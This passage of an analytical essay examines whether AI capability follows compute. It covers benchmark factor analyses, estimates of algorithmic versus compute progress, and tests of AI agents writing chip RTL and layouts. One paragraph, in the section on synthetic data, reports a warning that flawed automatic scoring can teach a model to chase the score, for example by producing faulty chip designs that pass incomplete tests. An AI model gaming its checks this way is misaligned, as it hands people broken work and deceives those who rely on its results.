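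S = θ_f log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to each model family f. Some families gained more ability than others from the same compute, but the abilities of all families varied along the same few dimensions. Ruan and colleagues then used these dimensions to predict scores on harder tasks. They accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5, and programming skill contributed most to the prediction.

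Of these studies, this one supports step 2 most directly. It links compute to broad ability within model families, where the training recipe changes little, and it predicts results on tasks outside the original table. But most families include only a few model sizes, and a straight line easily fits three or four points.

The same pattern appears in more recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the total variance across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks.

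### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, publishes the rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (The methods note on the same page swaps the last two figures, presumably by mistake.) If mathematics and coding were largely separate skills in these models, the gap between those two medians should be much wider. However, some of the correlations are based on as few as five models.

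This agreement led the group to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. Few models have taken all the same tests, so averaging their scores would be unfair to those that took the hard ones. The index instead assigns an ability C to each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α to each benchmark, and finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores together:

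expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts 27 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73 percent for GPT-5. The index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using other models that share benchmarks with both. It can therefore also track progress over time, and according to Epoch AI, its highest value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

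The index assumes a single dimension, so it cannot be evidence that only one exists. A highly specialised model can also get a low value despite being excellent in its own field, which is a serious limitation for a company that wants a chip-design model.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models differ beyond their general capability. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance, less than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied. Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar cases. Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and only barely. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's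 Claude, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models.

### Release date and size as common causes

A model from 2019 is worse than a model from 2025 at almost everything, so a table that contains models from both years will show strong correlations between benchmarks even if they test unrelated skills. Epoch AI warns about this problem in its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any other test would rank models released so far apart in the same order.

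Partial correlation estimates what remains between two tests, x and y, after removing the part that follows a third variable, here the release date t:

r_xy·t = (r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

In a made-up example, two tests correlate at 0.73, and each correlates with release date at 0.8. Controlling for date leaves a correlation of (0.73 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.25. If each test correlated with date at 0.6 instead, the remaining correlation would be 0.58. Time can therefore account for most of a high correlation or little of it, depending on how closely scores track release date.

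Scores in real data follow release date closely. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five main benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in each benchmark, equivalent to correlations of 0.69 to 0.85. But the benchmarks also correlated with one another much more strongly than in the example. The first component held 90 percent of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87. The average correlation was still 0.71 after Krakauer removed the time trend.

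Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar test on newer models and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. The test used July 2026 leaderboard data for 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, where a configuration is a model at one setting for how hard it reasons. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, instead removed the effect of model size, using 19 reasoning and language tasks and a large sample of open models.

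| Study | Control | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Parameters | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In all three studies, the shared dimension shrank but remained large. The size of the drop is uncertain. Zhu's 95 percent interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so date may make no difference. With only one row for each distinct model, the share started higher, at 90 percent, and fell by 24 points.

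Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. In the thesis, a conventional analysis finds one factor with 72 percent of the common variance, while one that lets size influence each ability finds two, with 41 and 36 percent. But Kearns found almost the same two factors after leaving size out and keeping only a mathematical conversion of the scores, so the conversion may be why the dominant factor disappeared.

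Another way to control for time is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer did this and found that the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among the next seven, and 64 percent among four released after September 2024. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models have begun to specialise, but concedes that four models are far too few to establish this. Ilić and Gignac's sample is more informative, although they did not design it to test the effect of time. The middle half of the models had reached the leaderboard within about 99 days of one another, and the average correlation was still 0.73. Many were adapted versions of older models, so the true range of ages was wider, but time probably explains only a small part of the correlation.

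If step 2 is correct, larger models should do better at everything, which would make scores on different tasks correlate. Controlling for size therefore removes evidence for step 2 along with any distortion, and any correlation that remains must come from other differences between models, such as the quality of their data. Controlling for date also removes too much, since newer models have usually had more compute as well as better methods. A controlled correlation is thus a poor estimate of how much scale matters. It is more useful for checking that something besides release date links the benchmarks.

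In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of model size directly, using more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They allowed for differences in later training and in who had submitted each model. Their statistical model related the answers to each question to a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of parameters was 1.05 for the general factor and 0.52 for the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For the factors specific to the other five benchmarks, it was between −0.08 and 0.13.

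Larger models in this sample were therefore generally better and knew more, but size had little effect on the remaining skills specific to particular benchmarks. Those skills depended more on later training, which sometimes involved a trade-off. For example, a set-up associated with instruction tuning went with much better instruction following (1.82) but worse results on long reasoning puzzles (−1.03). If some part of chip design relies on such a skill, a larger model may be no better at it until someone trains the model for it.

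### What the benchmarks measure

These studies assume that benchmarks with different names test different things, but often nobody has checked. If a "reasoning" benchmark mostly tests knowledge, its correlation with a knowledge benchmark is not evidence of general ability. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that more than half used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to test, or none at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from the same review that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that 27 percent included test material chosen for convenience.

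How a test presents its questions and scores the answers can also matter. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) started with 56 benchmarks and dropped four because formatting affected the ranking of models, and another four because the best model scored hardly better than the typical one. Hardy and colleagues found that questions from different benchmarks remained correlated in ways their factors could not explain. Their more flexible statistical models fitted well even when the team assigned questions to benchmarks at random. The general factor was stable throughout, but the names of the benchmarks only partly indicated what the questions had in common.

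Benchmarks that imitate paid work are more relevant to the chip argument. Zhu tested whether four of them, covering professional tasks, work at a computer terminal and customer service, measure anything beyond general ability, and found that they did not form a separate factor. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77 percent of the variance in scores on these benchmarks, and using three factors raised this to 81 percent. Because the other scores included the remaining work benchmarks, this was easier than predicting an unfamiliar kind of work from exams alone. By contrast, *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports that success on intelligence benchmarks has only a limited correlation with human preferences and performance on tasks.

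No single scale can correctly rank both people and models on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning that uses visual puzzles, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do no better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern.

In 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI extended its index from one skill to four and included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. They named the skills fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering (mostly older tests). The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-skill version. The best models ranked above every human group in science but below human experts on the fluid intelligence puzzles.

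The four skills are less certain than that improvement suggests. Only 6 percent of the cells in the table had a score, and repeated runs produced different skills until the researchers added two assumptions. They assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill. They also assumed that each new release in a family tends to improve on the last, which builds a time trend into the result. The contrast between the puzzles and the science questions is still visible in the raw scores, so a general factor among models cannot show which human jobs they are ready to take over. An engineer's job, for example, may depend on the skill at which models lag furthest behind people.

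### Why scores might move together

Perhaps the models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it helps with every task. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" possibility. The best evidence for it comes from *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), which compares the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks with and without giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. Without the extra training, the average agreement between two rankings was 0.52 on Kendall's tau, which means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time. Zhang (2026) considers this modest, but for normally distributed scores it corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.71, close to Epoch AI's median. After the extra training, the rankings agreed much better, and the table of scores became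 "essentially rank one", meaning that nearly all of it could be reproduced from a single number for each model.

This result suggests that models differ mainly in one general potential, and that much of the remaining variation comes from how well each model was prepared for each test. That potential could simply be the combined effect of size and good pretraining, so the result does not identify a mechanism. Obtaining the result also required suitable training material for every benchmark, and such material is scarce for expert chip work.

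Alternatively, the abilities could be separate, and developers could be working on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" possibility and sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for it. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training tasks for particular industries, which suggests the same thing, though they might do this even if skills carried over well.

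Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family may look better than another only because its developer trained it more on the kind of task in the test. When they gave all models the same task-related training, most of the sudden jumps in ability disappeared, including some that a change of scoring method could not explain.

Other studies have found more than one broad dimension. *AGC-Bench* (2026) identified a creativity factor across 83 models that persisted after controlling for fluid reasoning. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe* reports that knowledge mostly follows model size, while logical reasoning improves in models that do a lot of computation before they answer. If different inputs drive different abilities, the abilities will rise together only while developers keep increasing all of those inputs.

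Finally, some of the correlation must come from the format of the tests. Many consist of short, self-contained questions with one correct answer, often multiple-choice, so a model that has learned to handle that format scores higher on all of them. Format cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu's agentic benchmarks use a very different one and still correlate with academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other. But few benchmarks of any kind involve months of work or decisions that are hard to reverse.

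These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations for chip design. If one ability dominates, models should get better at chip design even when nobody trains them for it. If developers are raising separate skills, progress will depend on whether someone collects chip-design tasks and finds a way to score them. To the extent that scores reflect a shared test style, they could keep rising with little benefit to engineers. Epoch AI proposes testing the first explanation with an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training, to see whether its scores still follow the general dimension. Chip design is a reasonable candidate for this test because RTL is rare in ordinary training text, but outsiders seldom know what a developer has added to the training data.

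## How much of recent progress came from compute and data

In recent years AI developers have used more compute, invented better training methods and found better data at the same time, so we cannot tell from the improvement in their models alone how much each change contributed. This matters to the argument about automated chip design because better chips supply only compute.

Researchers combine gains from compute and algorithms into one measure called effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a new method matches the old performance with a quarter of the compute, a training run that uses as much compute as before has four times the effective compute. If the developer also uses four times as much compute, effective compute grows by a factor of 16, and each change accounts for half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

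### An estimate of sixfold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to give each of 179 models a single capability number, based on 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 got 1.60, GPT-4.5 got 2.09 and GPT-5 got 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

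They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta used the same recipe throughout each generation. The average value of k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units. With k fixed at that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year for the leading models of each period. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

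By these numbers, algorithms account for 0.30 of the 0.55 units, or roughly 54 percent. The other 0.25 units would take a 4.5-fold annual increase in training compute, which agrees with the four- to fivefold growth that Epoch AI calculated from developers' records in 2024.

The estimate is very uncertain because each Llama generation supplied only four models. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain a year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain, and the full range is 1 to 50 times a year. In capability units, algorithms added between 0.1 and 0.5 a year, or a fifth to nine tenths of the total. In addition, b includes everything that raises scores without adding training compute, so cleaner data counts as a better algorithm, and so does letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

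### Algorithms that need scale

The split also assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is often false. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. In it, a new architecture saves 10 percent of compute at 10^20 operations but is four times as efficient as the old one at 10^25. A developer who adopts it while scaling up gets the fourfold gain, but most of that gain required both the architecture and the compute, so any division of it between the two is partly arbitrary.

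Earlier research put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small models and added estimates from other papers, but could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Without larger training runs, developers would have gained far less from transformers.

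Davidson thinks this matters less for AI companies' internal figures. If a company compares its methods every few months at its current scale, compute has little time to grow between comparisons. But Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

Compute also helps researchers find algorithms in the first place. They need it to test ideas, and for methods that work only at large scale, the tests have to be large. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula borrowed from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

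rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling only research compute makes progress 37 percent faster. Doubling only labour, which includes work done by AI, makes it 46 percent faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that research at Anthropic had sped up over the past year and that AI had caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

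### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two names on the 2020 scaling-law paper and now both at Anthropic, released figures that seem to be evidence against scale. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and in many cases used considerably fewer.

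Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If leading training runs had grown 4.5-fold a year for the three years after its release in 2023, they would have reached almost 2 × 10^27, about twenty times Anthropic's figure. So compute probably contributed less for these models than the 46 percent implied by Ho and colleagues' averages.

Anthropic's claim to have used less than 10^26 operations in training covers most of its models this year, but not all. In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one commenter guessed that Anthropic's largest models had exceeded that figure, perhaps reaching 3 × 10^26. Other developers may also depend more on compute. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).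 And 10^26 operations is still more than 300 times what GPT-3 used, so the figure is weak evidence against the role of scale before 2023.

The total for one training run also omits the compute used in earlier experiments. If a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, the total omits the compute used to train the larger model too. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

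The cost of a single training run seems to be a small part of what an AI company spends on compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it sustains 40 percent of that and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Much of the rest goes to answering customers' requests, but some goes to research.

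Kaplan accepts that compute is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, he expects developers to keep using large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations for any single run.

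The scaling claim fits the 2026 Claude models well if it is restated to say that a developer with more total compute will make faster progress, but badly if it says that each new model is better mainly because its own training run was bigger. The restated claim is harder to test because companies publish so little about their experiments.

This matters for the chip argument because better chips would help largely by letting researchers run more experiments, and the exponent of 0.45 in Tadepalli's formula means that returns diminish unless labour grows as well. Algorithms are also a faster source of progress than chips. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they deliver the equivalent of a chip twice as fast in less than five months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold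 a year since 2024, and that growth includes higher sales as well as better designs.

### Falling loss in 2026

Anthropic's figures are consistent with continued improvement in pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki argues that most techniques other than pretraining only harness the intelligence that models acquire by learning to predict a very large body of data.

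In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's data as confirmation of the title's claim. The data are good evidence that loss has kept falling, but not that compute was the cause. Larger runs, better algorithms or more code in the training data could each have lowered the loss on OpenAI's code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that broader measures of capability did not speed up to the same degree.

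### The stock of human text

If developers do return to rapidly increasing the size of training runs, they will need more text. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI have made the best-known estimates of how much there is. In 2022 they predicted that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 update, they estimated that the stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends at the time continued.

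The estimate rose because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as books and other curated sources, and that training on the same text a few times did little harm. The first forecast had assumed a fixed limit, but better methods could change it.

At the corrected Chinchilla formula's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. This would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations, 270 times Anthropic's 10^26. Developers who prefer smaller models trained on more text, at say 100 tokens per parameter, could use the same stock for a run of 5.4 × 10^27 operations. Public text as a whole is therefore not yet a hard limit for models like most of the 2026 Claude releases. But these totals don't measure the supply of scarce specialist material, such as the work of chip engineers.

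### Synthetic data and checkable tasks

Developers can also train models on text that other models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when they trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before, the models lost the rarer parts of the original data over several generations and then began to produce nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this collapse did not happen if they kept the original data and added the synthetic text to it. Their experiment is closer to normal practice, since developers usually keep their human text. It shows that synthetic text need not ruin a model, but it doesn't show that synthetic text can replace human text indefinitely.

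Synthetic data is more useful when something outside the model can check it. A model can write a thousand solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program can keep those with the right answer. The check adds information that the model did not have. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check to score the model's answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

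Kaplan's article allows a broader comparison, because it sets pretraining loss beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the figures that 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
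| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within a company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Reducing loss is therefore only one way to make a model more capable, and step 2 of the chip argument describes only part of recent progress.

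The table does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, which o1 and o3 also use. Both take compute, so they are a different kind of scaling. The index also consists largely of tasks whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning should help most on these, so gains on other work may well be smaller.

Training on automatically scored tasks can also go wrong. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of such tasks, and Kaplan warns that a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended result. In chip design, a simulator could score the designs, but if its tests are incomplete, a model might learn to produce faulty designs that pass them.

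### How the forecasts have fared

One of the most detailed forecasts based on compute was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, using comparisons such as the amount of computation in a human brain, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. The median estimate was about 2050, which Cotra revised to about 2040 two years later. Those dates are still in the future, but the report's assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years already looks much too cautious. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the requirement halves in under five months, and even the lower estimate from Llama 2 gives six months.

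More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including some of his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

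| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

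The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario known for its very fast timeline, projected that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

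Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey from early 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

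A change in the trend explains part of the pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Todd had set his early forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Similarly, Ho and colleagues extended a straight line through the data up to September 2024, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Knowing exactly how much compute developers would buy would not have been enough to predict the change, because it came largely from a new way of using compute.

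Eighteen months of unusually fast progress is a short record, and future forecasts may not miss in the same direction. The misses were also concentrated in tests that a program can score. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

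## Tests of how well AI models design chips

A program can also score some parts of chip design, mainly the stage where engineers turn a specification into RTL. Since 2023, researchers have built a series of tests of this work, each harder than the last. The results are evidence about step 3 of the argument, that chip design is one of the tasks models get better at as they become more capable.

### Short exercises

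In the simplest tests, a model reads a written specification of a circuit and returns RTL code. A program checks that the code compiles, then simulates the circuit and a reference design on the same inputs and compares their outputs. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used hand-picked difficult inputs and more than 1,000 random ones for each task. Some tests also use proof software. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt.

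The best-known tests of this kind are VerilogEval, from the chip company Nvidia, and RTLLM. Their current versions have 156 and 50 problems, respectively. Typical tasks are to design a counter, an arithmetic circuit or a small controller that moves between a few states. The average VerilogEval solution is only 16 lines long, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026).

GPT-4o solved 63 percent of the second version of VerilogEval, but systems that let a model test and revise its code soon did much better. The trade publication I-Connect007 reported that the startup ChipAgents solved 152 of the 156 problems. Scores that high leave little to measure, partly because the tests themselves have faults. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) reports that only 195 of the reference solutions for 202 tasks from the two benchmarks passed both simulation and synthesis, the conversion of RTL into logic gates.

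Zhao (2026), in *Arch*, got a similar result by changing the language. Arch is a hardware language designed for AI models to write. Its compiler rejects common mistakes, such as two circuits driving the same wire, before any simulation, and translates code that passes these checks into ordinary SystemVerilog. Arch designs passed 441 of 443 tests from VerilogEval and a newer benchmark, CVDP, and Zhao attributes the two failures to bugs in the tests. The count covers only problems that Zhao considered in scope for the language, but a better language and compiler can apparently remove many of the errors these tests were built to detect.

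### Harder problems

Nvidia designed the CVDP test to leave models more room for improvement. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems from scratch, of which 783 passed quality checks (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*). The problems fall into 13 categories, including writing RTL, fixing bugs and writing tests. In one category, the model must combine several finished modules into a larger one, adding any logic needed to connect them. The model never sees the program that scores its answer.

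Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at the launch in June 2025, scoring 34 percent on the code-writing problems, compared with 29 percent for GPT-4.1 and 23 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. It fixed 53 percent of the bugs and wrote correct RTL from 48 percent of the specifications. But it succeeded only 6 percent of the time at writing checkers, the code that tests whether a circuit's outputs are right. This was a serious weakness because verification takes so much of engineers' time.

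Those models are now several generations old. Newer results can appear on a public leaderboard that the industry nonprofit Si2 announced in *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard*. However, scores on CVDP are not always comparable. *ChipCraftBrain*, for example, used only 302 of the problems and left out 187 on writing tests and assertions because they require a commercial simulator. A model can therefore score high on such a subset without being tested on the work at which models did worst.

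ChipBench has 44 tasks in writing RTL, 89 in debugging and 132 in writing the reference models that verification requires. Some of the RTL tasks come from open-source processors. For example, a model might have to write a branch predictor, which guesses which instruction a program will need next. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash tied for the best single-model score for writing RTL, at 30.7 percent, followed by DeepSeek-Coder at 29.3 percent. Pass rates for debugging were generally 5 to 20 points higher. On reference models in Python, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 13.3 percent and failed every task taken from a processor.

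In both sets of results, the models could not run a simulator, as any engineer would, so the scores underestimate what an agent could achieve with the same model. But the tasks are small. ChipBench solutions average 62 lines, while Yu and colleagues say industrial modules typically exceed 10,000. They supplied the finished submodules for tasks that needed them, because every model failed when it had to write the complete design.

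### Agents that build working hardware

*HSCO-Bench* (Tsai, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much more freedom. Each of the ten tasks starts with a program, such as a small image classifier, that runs slowly on a simple processor. The agent has to find the slow part, design an accelerator for it, connect the accelerator to the processor and change the program to use it. It writes the hardware in SystemC, a C++-based language that other software converts to RTL. The finished system runs on an FPGA, and its output must match the original program's.

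Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on seven of the ten tasks and GPT-5.4 on five. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 each succeeded on one, and Kimi K2.5 on none. But a working system counted as a success even if it was no faster. GPT-5.4 got a real speedup on only three programs, one of them by a factor of 16. Claude Opus 4.6 sped up five programs by a factor of three or more and two by 8 percent or less. The successful designs almost always had a single kind of accelerator and left most of the FPGA empty.

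The newest test is also the most relevant to the chip argument, because the agents design hardware for running language models. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on writing RTL for the decoders of small open models such as Llama 3.2. A decoder produces one token at a time and stores intermediate results for later steps. If it stores a wrong value, the current token may still be right, and the error may appear several tokens later. The reference designs run from about 6,800 to 32,000 lines, at least 400 times as long as an average VerilogEval solution.

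In one task, the agent adapts a working accelerator to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 24 layers. It has 12 hours and 420 tool calls, and a full round of checks on the reference design takes 162 minutes, so it cannot rely on trial and error. The design must then pass hidden tests with new inputs, resets and memory delays. In a second set of tasks, the agent starts with a correct design and has to make it at least 5 percent faster while using at most 2 percent more logic.

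| Model | Attempts that produced an accepted design | Attempts that made a correct design faster | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 48.3% | 47.9% | 25.0 |
| Sol 5.6 | 61.2% | 39.3% | 24.5 |
| Astra 6 | 49.8% | 32.0% | 16.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 55.9% | 28.9% | 16.5 |

The overall score is the product of the two success rates, each averaged across tasks. The results are impressive for designs of this size, but many of the agents' errors were hard to detect. Wang and colleagues tested 69 accepted designs on new inputs and under new conditions. About 96 percent of the runs were correct, but 45 of the designs failed at least one run. Fixing such a bug in a manufactured chip could mean paying for new masks. Trying to speed up a correct design was also risky, as 37 percent of attempts ended without a correct one.

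The information agents received affected their success more than the choice of model did. Agents produced an accepted design in 144 of 384 attempts when the tests reported only wrong outputs, and in 295 when the tests also identified the first wrong value in memory. Much of the progress in automated chip design could therefore come from better debugging tools, even if the models stay the same.

### From RTL to layout

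Physical design has fewer tests, and *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), which has 353 tasks, calls it an underexplored area for agents. The most informative study is *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* by Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026). GDS is the file format for a finished layout. The team had agents take PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, from RTL through synthesis and physical design to late corrections, called engineering change orders. The agents used commercial EDA tools and worked towards two timing targets. The team compared three agent designs and four models by quality of result, stages completed and cost.

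Instructions specific to chip design helped agents understand individual stages but did not ensure that the agents finished the whole process. Among agents that made similar progress, cost efficiency (design quality relative to the time and money spent) differed by a factor of up to 141. Success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent would be cheaper than an engineer.

Many of the failures in physical design came from the connection between the agent and the tools. Engineers control EDA software with Tcl, a scripting language, and a command that works in one version or mode may fail in another. Such failures are probably easier to fix than a lack of engineering skill. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) have built a system that keeps the tools running between commands, so that an agent can continue from where it left off. Three of them also worked on the PicoRV32 study, which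 recommends this kind of infrastructure, so they are not neutral on the point.

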